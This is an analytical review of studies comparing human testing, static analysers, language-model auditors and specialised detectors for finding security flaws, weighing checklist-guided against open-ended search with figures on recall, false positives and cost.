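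Low overlap between an analyser and a human tester is also weak evidence about lists, because two tools that both search by rules can overlap very little. The two analysers that Elder and colleagues used on OpenMRS found 598 and 235 flaws, with ten in common, an overlap of about 1%. Only one of them found any of the 58 injection flaws that static analysis caught. A similarly small overlap with a human tester therefore needn't result from the human's freedom to look for anything.

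### Planned tests against exploration

The manual tests on OpenMRS avoid some of these problems. For the planned tests, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases, mostly based on OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a list of security requirements. One requirement is to reject common passwords, so a tester tried to create an account with the password "Passw0rd". For the exploratory tests, 62 students each spent three hours looking for anything they could exploit.

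The overlap between the two methods can be calculated from the published counts. Thirty flaws were found by more than one method. Exploratory testers found 28 of these and planned tests found 26, and each of the 30 was found by at least one of the two, so both found 24. Exploratory testers therefore found about two-thirds of the planned tests' 37 flaws and missed 13, and they found 161 flaws that the planned tests missed. Of all the flaws found by either method, 12% were found by both.

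The methods also differed in the types of flaws they found. The table covers five of the OWASP Top 10 categories and the flaws that fit none of the ten.

| Flaws in OpenMRS | Planned | Exploratory | Automated | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 2 | 15 | 1 | 261 |
| Injection | 5 | 119 | 11 | 58 |
| Insecure design | 7 | 26 | 2 | 36 |
| Login and identity | 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Logging and monitoring | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
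| Outside the Top 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 436 |

Almost two-thirds of the flaws that the students found through free exploration were injection flaws, including 100 cases of cross-site scripting. This flaw is easy to test for, because a tester can paste the same fragment of code into one form after another. The planned tests found far fewer flaws, but these fell into nine of the ten OWASP categories, compared with seven for exploration. The list directed testers to subjects that they might otherwise have neglected. However, OWASP wrote both the standard behind the tests and the categories used for scoring, which probably helped the planned tests to cover more categories.

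The comparison also favours exploration in other ways. Students spent about 186 hours exploring, and they did so without a list only after a semester of working with one, in a course where they had already written planned tests for the same system. However, exploration also found flaws faster. Twelve teams of students averaged 2.2 flaws an hour when exploring and 0.7 with planned tests, a statistically significant difference.

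In Austin's study, planned tests found 63 flaws in OpenEMR and 37 in Tolven, while exploratory testing found 12 and none. The exploratory testers had less time, with 30 hours on OpenEMR and 15 on Tolven. The planned tests took six to eight hours to run on each system, but their designers had already spent 60 hours developing the method and writing the plan. Of the 100 flaws found by planned tests, 66 concerned audit records, such as a failure to log who had viewed a patient's file. Elder and colleagues point out that 58 of the plan's 137 tests were about logging, compared with five of the 131 tests for OpenMRS, where planned tests found three logging flaws. This is not a controlled comparison, because the systems differ, but it is good evidence that the contents of a list affect the types of flaw an audit finds.

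Static analysis found no logging flaws in any of these three systems. A logging flaw is usually a failure to record an event, which may leave no suspicious line for a rule to match.

Austin also says that the planned tests found every flaw that exploration had found in OpenEMR, which would be strong evidence against open-ended search. This can't be true of individual flaws, because by his own counts exploration found two SQL injection flaws in OpenEMR and the planned tests found one. It may be true of types of flaw.

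All four methods missed flaws in Tolven that two students later found when they examined it for a class, using a mix of tools and manual testing. The students found cross-site scripting in five input fields and a way to disable the system.

### What a second tool adds

Adding another tool can create little extra work or a great deal. On OpenMRS, the first static analyser gave 698 warnings, four of them false, and found 598 flaws. The second gave 264 warnings, 16 of them false, and found 225 more flaws. Among the attack tools, OWASP's free scanner ZAP gave 550 warnings and found 12 flaws. A commercial tool then found only 11 more flaws but gave 2,862 warnings, of which 2,597 were false.

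Nearly all of those false warnings came from one rule, for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Without that rule, 69% of the tool's warnings would have been correct, rather than 9%. The rule also gave 53 correct warnings, but all were about other types of flaw that the malformed requests had exposed, including cross-site scripting and error messages that reveal too much. A tool that tests for one type of flaw can therefore find another, provided that it runs the program and reports unexpected behaviour. A static rule that matches a fixed pattern has much less opportunity to do this.

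Other comparisons of tools and people are smaller. Elder and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Scandariato and others, in which nine participants worked more efficiently with static analysers than with attack tools, although they found the attack tools more fun.

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) examined 12 small web applications written by Claude Opus 4.8. Of 75 confirmed findings, 28 came only from static analysis, 24 only from automated attacks and 11 only from manual tests, while 12 came from more than one method. Another ten candidates proved false on review. Andročec counted all flaws of one type in an application as a single finding, which makes overlap between methods more likely, but 84% of the findings still came from only one method.

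This separation arose partly because the manual tests targeted flaws that tools can't detect without information about what the application is for. One test tried to change the price in an order. Manual testing also confirmed the most serious flaw, a secret key written into the code that let an attacker forge other users' login tokens. None of the scanners had shown that this flaw could be exploited.

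### A new class of flaw, and the case for rules

Zhang and colleagues built their scanner because ordinary analysers have few rules for AI agents. An agent often reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to files, databases and other services. A configuration file lists the connections and their permissions. This file can introduce a flaw by giving an agent access to a whole disk when it needs only one folder, even if no line of the program's code is faulty.

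The researchers assembled a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws. Agent Audit found 40 of them and gave six false warnings. Semgrep, with its general rules, found ten and gave no false warnings, but it missed all ten flaws in MCP configurations because it had no rules for them.

The same researchers wrote both the scanner and the benchmark, so the score of 40 out of 42 mostly shows that the scanner has rules for the flaws they had in mind. The score is poor evidence of how many flaws the scanner would find in agents built by other people. Semgrep's zero is more informative, since it doesn't depend on how well Agent Audit performs. One of Agent Audit's two misses had the same cause, since the researchers hadn't implemented the rule for that flaw, which involved a background process.

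Supporters of static analysis can reasonably reply that once somebody understands a flaw, an engineer can write a rule for it and check every program from then on. The airline, for example, could require every call to `refund` to use the amount the customer paid. The check would take almost no time, since Agent Audit scans 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds. A static analyser also gives the same warnings every time it runs on the same code, whereas repeated runs of a language model can disagree a great deal.

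The reply is convincing for flaws that recur in a recognisable form. But somebody has to find the first example without a rule, and no one will write rules for everything that every program is meant to do. Adding rules also increases the time spent on false warnings. Austin spent about 18 hours sorting through 2,315 warnings on Tolven to find 50 real flaws.

### Language models as filters

Language models can do some of this sorting. Iranmanesh and colleagues built ZeroFalse, which gives a model each CodeQL warning with the surrounding code and the path from source to sink. The prompt also includes guidance for the flaw type, such as what makes the sink dangerous and which protections are common. The model then decides whether the warning is real. In the example with the list of values, it could work out that `bar` is always "moresafe".

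The researchers tested ten models on a standard Java benchmark and on warnings from seven open-source projects. They scored each model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. On the real projects, GPT-5 scored 0.955 with a recall of 0.914, which implies a precision of almost 100%. The filter therefore removed nearly all the false warnings but also discarded about 9% of the real flaws. Results depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on the benchmark but only 0.372 on the real projects. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

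Prompts with guidance for the specific flaw type consistently gave better results than generic prompts. This is evidence that category lists help in judging suspected flaws, but not that they help in finding them. The model could only remove warnings that CodeQL had already raised, so it received none about flaws that no CodeQL rule covered.

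## Language models told which flaw to look for

ZeroFalse uses a language model to judge suspected flaws that an analyser has already flagged. Researchers have also had models find flaws themselves, and some have compared prompts that name a flaw type with prompts that leave the search open. Naming a type usually helps in these comparisons, but the researchers often named it because they already knew the flaw was there.

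### One broad search or forty narrow ones

Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. Developers usually can't correct a contract after releasing it, so many pay for an audit first. *LLM-SmartAudit* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated auditor in which agents with different roles, such as auditor and programming expert, discuss a contract's code.

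The system has a broad mode and a targeted mode. In both, the agents first work out what the contract is for and finish by writing a report. In between, agents in the broad mode discuss any vulnerabilities they can think of, while those in the targeted mode work through 40 scenarios, each giving detection advice and examples for one type of flaw. For each scenario, they either describe a flaw or say there is none.

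Wei and colleagues first tested the system on small contracts with ten types of flaw, ten contracts per type. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a plain prompt detected 84 of the 100 flaws, the broad mode 88 and the targeted mode 98. Two types account for the whole difference between the modes. One is transaction order dependence, which lets somebody profit by getting a transaction processed ahead of another person's. The broad mode found three of these ten flaws and the targeted mode found all ten. The other is gas limitation, where a contract can stop working because an operation needs more computation than the blockchain allows. The broad mode found six of these ten and the targeted mode found nine. On the other eight types, each mode found 79 of the 80 flaws.

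This is some of the best evidence that general reviewers miss the same flaws. The older GPT-3.5 found none of the ten transaction-order flaws with the plain prompt, two in the broad mode and nine in the targeted mode. Apparently the models could recognise this flaw but seldom checked for it unless told to, although the advice and examples in the scenario may also have helped.

A harder test used 102 projects from Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete for rewards. The audit reports listed 1,408 medium- or high-risk flaws. Wei and colleagues separated flaws of specific types, which a tool can in principle recognise, from complex logic flaws, which normally require an expert.

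| Flaws found in 102 projects | Broad mode | Targeted mode |
|---|---|---|
| Specific types (304) | 92 (30%) | 147 (48%) |
| Complex logic (1,104) | 110 (10%) | 525 (48%) |
| All (1,408) | 202 (14%) | 672 (48%) |

The targeted mode had its biggest advantage on complex logic flaws. This is surprising, because people usually leave a search open to catch such flaws. The later journal version, *Advanced Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection via LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), still recommends the broad mode for contracts with unusual economic rules, because a scan for common bugs might miss a subtle flaw in them. The 2024 results don't support this advice, but they don't refute it either, because the paper gives only totals. The 202 flaws from the broad mode may all be among the 672 from the targeted mode, or the targeted mode may have missed many of them. The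 paper also lists 11 flaws that were missing from the human auditors' reports, but not which mode found them.

The paper reports no false positives for the 102 projects. On the small contracts, each mode with GPT-4o gave one false positive in 100 checks for flaws that were absent. The projects contain 6,454 contracts, so running every scenario on every contract would take about 258,000 checks. At that rate, they would produce about 2,600 false reports alongside the 672 real flaws, a precision of 21%. The true precision could be much higher or lower, because the rate is based on a single false positive in each mode.

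The targeted mode also searched far more, using 40 scenarios where the broad mode used a single discussion. If all flaws were equally easy to find and runs were independent, five runs of the broad mode would together find 54% of them, more than the targeted mode did. Real runs tend to find the same easy flaws again, so five would probably not be enough to match the targeted mode, but 40 might be. Wei and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the broad mode, so some of the targeted mode's advantage may come from the extra searching rather than from the list.

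Later work on smart contract auditing has mostly used a list of flaw types without testing whether the list helps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection*, wrote a separate GPT-4 prompt for each of 13 flaw types, with rules and worked examples. On average, the prompts caught 92% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 13% of the samples without them. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers also used some of the test flaws to develop the prompts. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, named six types in a single prompt and combined the answers of several small models. The system's top five answers included the known flaw for 60% of 108 vulnerable contracts. Neither group reports a comparison with an open-ended prompt. *Logic Meets Magic* (2025) found that better prompts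 can reduce false positives, but that models which detect more flaws often produce more false positives.

### Prompts that contain the right answer

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, by Neef and colleagues, includes an open-ended prompt. The researchers chose four WordPress plugins (add-ons that give a website extra functions), each with one publicly known vulnerability. Six models examined each plugin three times with each of five prompts, producing 360 reports.

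| Prompt | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Low effort | "Find vuln." |
| Simple general | All OWASP Top 10 vulnerabilities |
| Advanced general | The same, with a four-step procedure |
| Simple specific | Vulnerabilities of the type known to be in the plugin |
| Advanced specific | The same, with a four-step procedure |

Only the low-effort prompt is strictly open-ended. Neef and colleagues also class the two general prompts as open-ended, although these refer to a list of ten categories.

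Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its reports, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 48% each, GPT-5.4 in 47%, and two Qwen models in 37% and 35%. The specific prompts did better overall than the others, while the four-step procedure made little difference. Three of the six models did best with the simple specific prompt. MiniMax, however, did best with the simple general prompt and worst with the advanced specific one.

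The choice of prompt could affect the three leading commercial models' results on only two of the four plugins. These models found the flaw in FormGent with every prompt. No model found the flaw in Responsive Lightbox in 90 attempts, although 36 of those attempts used a prompt that named the correct type, cross-site scripting. The plugin makes the visitor's text safe but then rearranges it, which can make it dangerous again. The models that examined this line of code saw the protection and concluded that the code was secure. Naming the type can direct a model to the right code, but it doesn't help if the model then misjudges that code.

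The reports contained more than 1,600 findings in total. For half of the models, the low-effort prompt produced the reports with the most findings, including one from Claude with 48. Neef and colleagues suggest that hallucination may explain such outliers. This is plausible, but they checked only whether each report contained the known flaw. The published detection rates imply that 167 did, so about nine in ten findings went unchecked.

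The scoring therefore favours the specific prompts, which named the only type of flaw that counted. If an open-ended prompt led a model to five other real vulnerabilities but not the known one, the report counted as a failure. The study gives good evidence that a model is more likely to find a flaw when told its type, but it can't show whether the open-ended prompts found fewer flaws in total, or which other flaws they found.

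Results also varied between identical runs. Gemini's three runs agreed on whether the known flaw was present for 95% of prompt-plugin combinations, compared with 75% for Claude and 50% for the Qwen models. But Gemini was consistent partly because it missed the same flaws every time.

### A detailed protocol against one sentence

In Neef and colleagues' study, extra instructions made little difference once the prompt had named the flaw type. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared a much longer set of instructions with a single sentence asking for all design and security defects, and found no reliable benefit from the longer set. Under the longer instructions, a model reviews code under four headings (design, security, interfaces and maintainability) and then challenges its own findings. These headings are broader than flaw types, though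 the maintainability heading includes specific reminders to look for code that can never run and for hidden failures.

Kwon first compared the two prompts on five files that govern what AI agents may do. A quality engineer had already recorded eight defects in these files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully identified two of the eight with the protocol and none with the sentence. However, the model did both reviews in the same session, starting with the protocol, and whoever graded the results knew which prompt had produced each review.

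Kwon then repeated the test three times, with separate sessions and a grader that didn't know which prompt had produced each result. The protocol scored 6 out of 24 and the sentence 5 out of 24. With the sentence, the model now found both of the defects that it had previously found with only one of the prompts.

For a larger test, Kwon fixed the analysis in advance and ran 184 reviews with two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models reviewed 13 files with 16 known defects, plus seven files whose defects had been corrected. When partial identifications counted, recall was 7.3 percentage points lower with the protocol than with the sentence (95% interval, 1.0 to 14.6 points lower). When only full identifications counted, it was 6.3 points lower (interval, 15.6 points lower to 2.1 points higher). On this stricter count, using Opus instead of Haiku raised recall by 16.7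 points. The protocol also showed no advantage in another 184 reviews with older models.

This is best read as a null result and a warning about small first tests, not as evidence that structure is harmful. The protocol is about 54 kilobytes long, and its length may have cancelled out some benefit from its content. Three of the 16 defects also went unfound under every condition, so the prompts could differ on only 13.

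In Kwon's first comparison, each prompt also produced 15 to 20 findings that the other missed. Without a baseline from repeated reviews with the same prompt, this isn't evidence that the two ways of searching find different flaws. The totals were also unstable, with 49 findings from the protocol prompt and 47 from the sentence prompt in the first test, but 45 and 64 with separate sessions.

Three of the engineer's eight defects were problems with a document, such as text that broke off mid-section. The model found none of them with either prompt in either test. The one-sentence prompt did not list specific flaw types, but it asked only for design and security defects, which may have led the model to ignore presentation problems.

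### Six flaw types in eleven web applications

In a 2025 study, Semgrep had two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, search 11 open-source Python web applications for six types of flaw. Each type had its own prompt, which was run on every application whether or not that type was present. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 findings by hand. Both models are long out of date, and Semgrep sells a scanner that competes with such agents, but few studies break down their results by type in such detail.

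| Flaw type named in the prompt | Claude Code: real findings | False share | Codex: real findings | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 | 90% | 5 of 37 | 86% |
| Insecure direct object reference | 13 of 59 | 78% | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 | 86% | 8 of 17 | 53% |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 95% | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 | 88% | 8 of 23 | 65% |
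| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 84% | 0 of 28 | 100% |

An insecure direct object reference lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker choose where the server sends requests.

Semgrep concludes that Claude Code was good at understanding context, which helps with object references, and bad at following data through several files, which finding injection flaws requires. The figures support the second point better than the first. Ten of Claude Code's 13 real object-reference findings came from one application, where all ten of its reports were correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 object-reference reports (6%) were real, about the same rate as for SQL injection. Its apparent strength may therefore reflect one application with weak access checks. The other agent, Codex, did best on path traversal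 and found no real object-reference flaws.

The prompt's wording probably added to the false reports. Semgrep told the agent that somebody had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of the named type, even when the application might have had none. Neef and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in their simple general prompt that it is fine to find nothing. Semgrep didn't try a neutral version, so the size of this effect is unknown. Some of the false reports were harmless advice, such as suggestions to rewrite a database query that was already safe.

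Semgrep also ran Claude Code's general security review command on three of the applications. The command found one cross-site scripting flaw in total, although the type-specific prompt had found ten real object-reference flaws in one of these applications. This seems to favour naming types, but Anthropic designed the command to review code changes, not whole applications, and it had one attempt per application while the type-specific prompts had six.

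Naming the flaw type still left the agent to choose where to search. When Semgrep repeated the object-reference prompt on three applications, the runs differed in where the agent looked and how much it reported. In one application, the first run found a flaw in the code that handles users, while the later runs concentrated on events and notes. Semgrep attributes this variation to the limited amount of code a model can keep track of at once.

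Semgrep's 2026 update suggests that this choice is now the bigger problem. Semgrep's product, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, found 43.5% of the known flaws in the benchmark, while the same model with only a guided prompt found 12.6%, at almost the same precision. GPT-5.5 with a guided prompt found 9.2%. The product first lists the places where requests enter the application and the potentially dangerous operations, then gives them to the model one at a time. According to Semgrep, a model working alone can miss up to 90% of the entry points.

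Semgrep built both the product and the benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Still, the explanation fits the Osaka experiment, where human readers who saw fewer diagrams found fewer defects. A swarm with one agent per flaw type could also miss flaws if all its agents overlook the same parts of the program.

Semgrep says that better prompts also helped, roughly doubling the models' recall. The prompts combined several kinds of guidance, so it is unclear which kind made the difference. Precision rose from 14% for Claude Code in 2025 to 71% for Opus 4.8 in 2026, but the models and the test material also changed between the two studies, so the rise can't be attributed to guidance.

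### False alarms by flaw type

False alarms vary by flaw type even when the prompt names no type. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, whether each of 2,740 Java samples from an OWASP benchmark contained a vulnerability. The benchmark assigns every sample, vulnerable or safe, to one flaw type.

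The model flagged 99% of the safe samples for SQL injection, 100% for command injection and 97% for path traversal. It flagged 61% for weak random numbers and none for insecure cookies, but it also missed 92% of the real cookie flaws. Its near-perfect recall on injection flaws therefore meant very little, since it flagged almost every sample that involved a database or a system command. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to superficial cues, such as function names that the model had learned to associate with vulnerabilities.

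Larger models can show a different pattern. In ZeroFalse, which used the same benchmark, Iranmanesh and colleagues found that the best models were almost perfect at judging alerts about SQL and command injection, while several others scored near zero on weak cryptography. Semgrep's agents, however, did especially badly on SQL injection. This is probably because ZeroFalse gave its models the data's path, while Semgrep's agents had to trace it through a whole application. If so, how hard a flaw type is for a language model depends partly on the help the model gets.

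Tailored prompts don't remove the variation between flaw types either. Among the 13 prompts for smart contracts, the false positive rate ranged from zero for weak randomness to 40% for missing events, where a contract fails to announce an important change. Li and colleagues also found large differences between CWE types with detectors built for fixed types. The precision of a list-guided audit therefore depends partly on which types are on the list.

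### Naming the right type and running through the whole list

Neef and colleagues defend their specific prompts on the grounds that a user could repeat the prompt for each of the most common vulnerability types. That is a reasonable way to use a list, but they did not test it. Running prompts for all four of the study's flaw types on each plugin would mean that three of the four named a type other than the known flaw's. The time those prompts take and the false reports they produce count against using the list.

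David, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?*, measured this drawback with early models. They took 52 contracts that attackers had exploited and asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each of 38 flaw types, with a definition of the type. It answered yes for 32 of the 73 flaws that were present (44%) and for 740 of the 1,868 that were absent (40%). The prompts would have looked fairly successful if tested only on the flaws that were present. Over the whole list, only 4% of the yes answers were correct, hardly better than guessing.

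*Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023) cites this result as evidence that false positives are the main obstacle to using language models as auditors. Current models are far more capable, and the yes-or-no format gave GPT-4 no room to reason before answering. Some of the 740 may have been real flaws, because David and colleagues counted a flaw as real only if attackers had used it. But each flaw type on a list still gives a model another chance to report a false positive.

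Suppose a list has k types and a program contains a flaw of exactly one of them. An agent reports that flaw with probability h when its prompt names the right type, and files a false report with probability f when its prompt names any other type. In the long run, if no agent reports anything outside its assigned type,

precision = h / (h + (k − 1)f)

A study that tells the model only the right flaw type measures h but not f. When h is 0.92, the average recall of the 13 contract prompts, precision depends heavily on the other two numbers.

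| | 13 types | 38 types |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.13 | 37% | 16% |
| f = 0.01 | 88% | 71% |

The first row uses the average false positive rate of those prompts, and the second uses the rate from LLM-SmartAudit's small contracts. A long list is practical at the lower rate, but at the higher rate someone would have to discard about five false reports for every real flaw. A reliable automatic check of each report would help by lowering f, as long as it didn't discard too many real flaws.

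The formula covers only the drawbacks of a list. A list improves on open-ended search if its k prompts find more flaws than k open-ended runs do, or find flaws that those runs keep missing. This may sometimes happen, since both GPT models usually overlooked transaction-order flaws until a prompt named that type. But none of these studies both compares a full pass through a list with an equal number of open-ended runs and checks every finding.

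## Detectors for named weaknesses against general coding agents

Developers can build a list of flaw types into the software around a language model instead of putting it in the prompt. Such a detector looks for a few CWE types by a fixed procedure in which the model carries out only some of the steps. Li and colleagues compared five of these detectors with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and with four static analysers. They used 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types in C, C++ and Java, and 24 live open-source projects or parts of projects.

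Three of the detectors work on Java. In IRIS, a model identifies which of a project's functions bring in outside data and which are dangerous, and CodeQL then traces data from the first group to the second. LLMDFA also has a model identify these functions, but gives it a few examples. INFERROI has a model identify which calls acquire and release a resource, such as an open file, and then looks for paths on which the program never releases it. The other two detectors work on C and C++. RepoAudit has a model describe the paths a value can take, then checks them with fixed logic. KNighter has a model write new rules for a static analyser, based on past fixes.

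### The agents also had a flaw type to look for

Codex and Claude Code could open any file and follow any lead, but their prompts specified a CWE type. In each live project, Li and colleagues had every tool look for only one type, such as memory leaks in the Linux sound drivers. The study therefore compares searching for a named type with and without a fixed procedure, and does not test open-ended search.

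The eight types are memory leaks, use of memory after its release, null-pointer errors, unreleased resources, path traversal, command injection, code injection and cross-site scripting. Each detector supports only a few types, so Li and colleagues chose eight that at least one detector supports. Because the benchmark contains only these types, an agent would gain no recall by finding any other kind of flaw, such as the airline's excessive refund.

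*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) gives an idea of how much such a benchmark leaves out. It uses a random sample of 50 vulnerable functions from recent public reports. RepoAudit covers both the flaw type and the language for only two of the 50, and it found one of those two flaws.

### Results on known flaws and live projects

The general agents had the highest recall on the known vulnerabilities. The table gives the Java results and the warnings from live projects in all three languages. The five specialised detectors here use GPT-5.4, the same model as Codex, while Claude Code uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. The totals differ because some tools don't cover every flaw type.

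| | Known Java flaws found | Live warnings checked | Real | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 127 of 155 (82%) | 131 | 28 | 79% |
| Codex | 99 of 155 (64%) | 44 | 35 | 20% |
| INFERROI | 33 of 50 (66%) | 352 | 14 | 96% |
| IRIS | 33 of 105 (31%) | 268 | 57 | 79% |
| LLMDFA | 1 of 39 (3%) | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| RepoAudit | C and C++ only | 414 | 19 | 95% |
| KNighter | C and C++ only | 270 | 12 | 96% |
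| SpotBugs | 23 of 155 (15%) | 631 | 87 | 86% |
| CodeQL | 22 of 155 (14%) | 829 | 125 | 85% |
| Semgrep | 7 of 105 (7%) | 369 | 24 | 93% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | C and C++ only | 345 | 50 | 86% |

The agents did better even on the flaw types that the detectors were built to find. INFERROI looks only for unreleased resources and found 66% of them, against 78% for Codex and 90% for Claude Code. IRIS found 31% of the flaws of the four types it covers, against 57% for Codex and 78% for Claude Code. Li and colleagues took the flaws of those four types from CWE-Bench-Java, a benchmark that IRIS's developers, Ziyang Li, Dutta and Naik, assembled in *LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2024).

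Li and colleagues conclude that the fixed procedures limit the models. The best evidence is that a stronger model barely helped the detectors. With GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-4, IRIS raised fewer warnings (443 instead of 801) but also found fewer of the known flaws (33 instead of 43).

Many of the missed flaws involved functions that the tools didn't recognise. To find a memory leak, a tool has to identify which functions allocate memory and which release it, and large projects have their own. CodeQL's built-in rules recognise the standard `malloc` but not the Linux kernel's `dev_alloc_skb`. When Li and colleagues supplied the names of such functions, CodeQL's recall on memory leaks in C and C++ rose by 50 percentage points and RepoAudit's by 48. With the same names, Codex reached 90% and Claude Code 96%. For this type of flaw, information about the project mattered at least as much as naming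 the type.

### Flaws that only one group found

The static analysers added very little to the set of known flaws found. CodeQL alone found at most three, all path traversal, and the tools based on language models had already found most of the rest.

Li and colleagues describe the specialised detectors as partly complementary to the agents, but the Java results limit how much the detectors can have added. Claude Code missed only 28 of the 155 Java flaws, including five path traversal flaws and five unreleased resources. Comparing results by flaw type shows that the three Java detectors found at most 19 flaws that Claude Code missed, and possibly far fewer. At least 48 of their 67 detections therefore repeated its own.

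Some of the additions may also be due to chance, because Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and identical runs of an agent can differ a lot, as they did for Semgrep. A second run of Claude Code might have found some of the same flaws as the detectors.

However, one sign of a systematic difference is that the flaws that the agents missed tended to be in longer files, whereas file length hardly affected IRIS and INFERROI. Both use conventional program analysis to reduce the code to a compact map of its possible paths, so they don't depend on a model reading thousands of lines closely. Even in a short stretch of code, an agent can misread the order of events. Claude Code missed one leak because it saw the later code that released the memory, but not that an earlier `return` would keep the program from reaching it.

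### Few findings in live projects

The agents compared less well on the live projects. Codex reported 35 real problems and Claude Code 28 across all 24 projects, while CodeQL reported at least 125. IRIS covered only half of the projects but reported 57, all path traversal. On the same three projects, Codex reported five real path traversal problems and Claude Code four.

These are counts of warnings, and several may share a root cause, so IRIS didn't necessarily find ten times as many flaws. Still, the gap is hard to explain given the agents' high recall on known flaws. In OpenOLAT, a learning platform with almost two million lines of code, Codex gave one path traversal warning and Claude Code two. IRIS gave 131, of which 41 were real. The agents apparently stopped after a few good examples, while IRIS checked every connection between a source and a sink. Anyone who wants a complete list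 of one type of flaw would probably benefit from a specialised detector, despite the many false warnings.

The agents may also have had an advantage on the known flaws, because descriptions and fixes for them were public before the models' training ended. Li and colleagues read the session logs and found no explicit reliance on this information, but familiarity with the code from training could have influenced the results without appearing in the logs.

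The shares of false warnings also deserve some caution, because Codex labelled the warnings, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project. Codex never exceeded either limit, so they probably checked all 44 of its warnings, which makes its low share of false ones more credible. Codex also made 32 tool calls per warning, compared with Claude Code's 21, which suggests that it investigated each possible flaw more thoroughly before reporting it.

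### Why the warnings were false

Li and colleagues inspected 355 reports by hand to develop a classification of errors, then had Codex apply it to 5,896 false positives. In 63% of them, the tool was wrong about what the code does, for example by treating a harmless operation as dangerous. Another 15% came from looking at too little of the program. For instance, Claude Code reported a leak in a function that didn't release memory, although the function's caller would release it.

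In another 9%, the tool overlooked a safeguard, and in 7% it followed a path the program can't take. Only four false positives arose mainly because a model departed from its prompt or the definition of the flaw type.

The 63% is weaker evidence about detectors in general than it seems. IRIS with the old GPT-4 produced almost a third of all false positives, and 88% of its errors were of this sort, partly because it mistook Java's ordinary `Map.put()` for a dangerous operation. The researchers also checked for this error first and assigned only one cause per warning, so they counted it as the cause even when a warning had others. For CodeQL, the most common cause was too little context (36%).

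### Cost

Codex cost an average of $5.38 per live project and Claude Code cost $9.67, and both took about 15 minutes. Claude Code was cheaper per warning, but so many of its warnings were false that each real one cost about $8.30, compared with $3.70 for Codex.

Limiting a detector to a few named flaw types does not necessarily make it cheaper to run. With GPT-5.4, the average cost of the specialised detectors ranged from about $2 per project for IRIS and KNighter to $85 for RepoAudit. With its original model, RepoAudit averaged $173 per project and cost $1,248 on the most expensive one. LLMDFA averaged 25 hours per project even with GPT-5.4. The static analysers had no model fees, and their average times ranged from under a minute for Semgrep to an hour for the Clang Static Analyzer.

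### Bugs that direct inspection misses

A more recent experiment gives a clearer example of flaws that a model tends to overlook when it reads code. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, studied 11 open-source web applications with 1.16 million lines of Python. They combined Claude Opus 5.5 with CrossHair, a tool that looks for inputs that make a function fail. Take these lines from Apache Superset, a program for exploring data:

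```python
if value.isdigit():
    return int(value)
```

CrossHair treats `value` as an unknown and collects the conditions it must meet for the program to reach each line. It then uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for an input that meets them and still causes a failure. The superscript character "²" is one such input. Python's `isdigit` accepts it as a digit, but `int` can't convert it to a number, so the application returns a server error.

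CrossHair needs a contract for each function, stating what must be true before the function runs and when it returns. It also needs a simulated database, since the solver can't reason about a real one. Ordinary applications have neither, so an agent wrote both. With the contracts alone, CrossHair could run 4.5% of the 5,406 functions under study. Adding the simulated database and web framework raised this to 81%.

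CrossHair flagged 1,609 functions, but a separate agent judged that only 226 had a real bug. Tests on the unmodified applications reproduced bugs in 221. The agent that wrote the contracts noticed 829 more reproducible bugs on its own while writing them.

For comparison, the same model inspected the same files directly, and its reports led to 1,824 reproducible bugs. This inspection was also taxonomy-guided rather than open-ended, but its categories were very broad. Four agents checked every file, one each for logic errors, edge cases, data integrity and error handling.

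The swarm missed 73 (33%) of the 221 bugs that CrossHair found. That alone is weak evidence that the two methods find different bugs, because the swarm also missed 27% of the bugs that the same model had noticed while writing contracts. Two readings of the same code by one model differ, and Granberry and colleagues did not repeat the inspection to measure how much.

The 45 bugs that only CrossHair found are better evidence, because the model had missed them in both readings. Almost all involve unusual input that passes every check before the line that fails. One application crashed on an empty list in `{"max": []}`, and another on the malformed address `//[`. In the chat program Zulip, a new password of 108 characters caused a server error because a password-strength library accepts at most 100.

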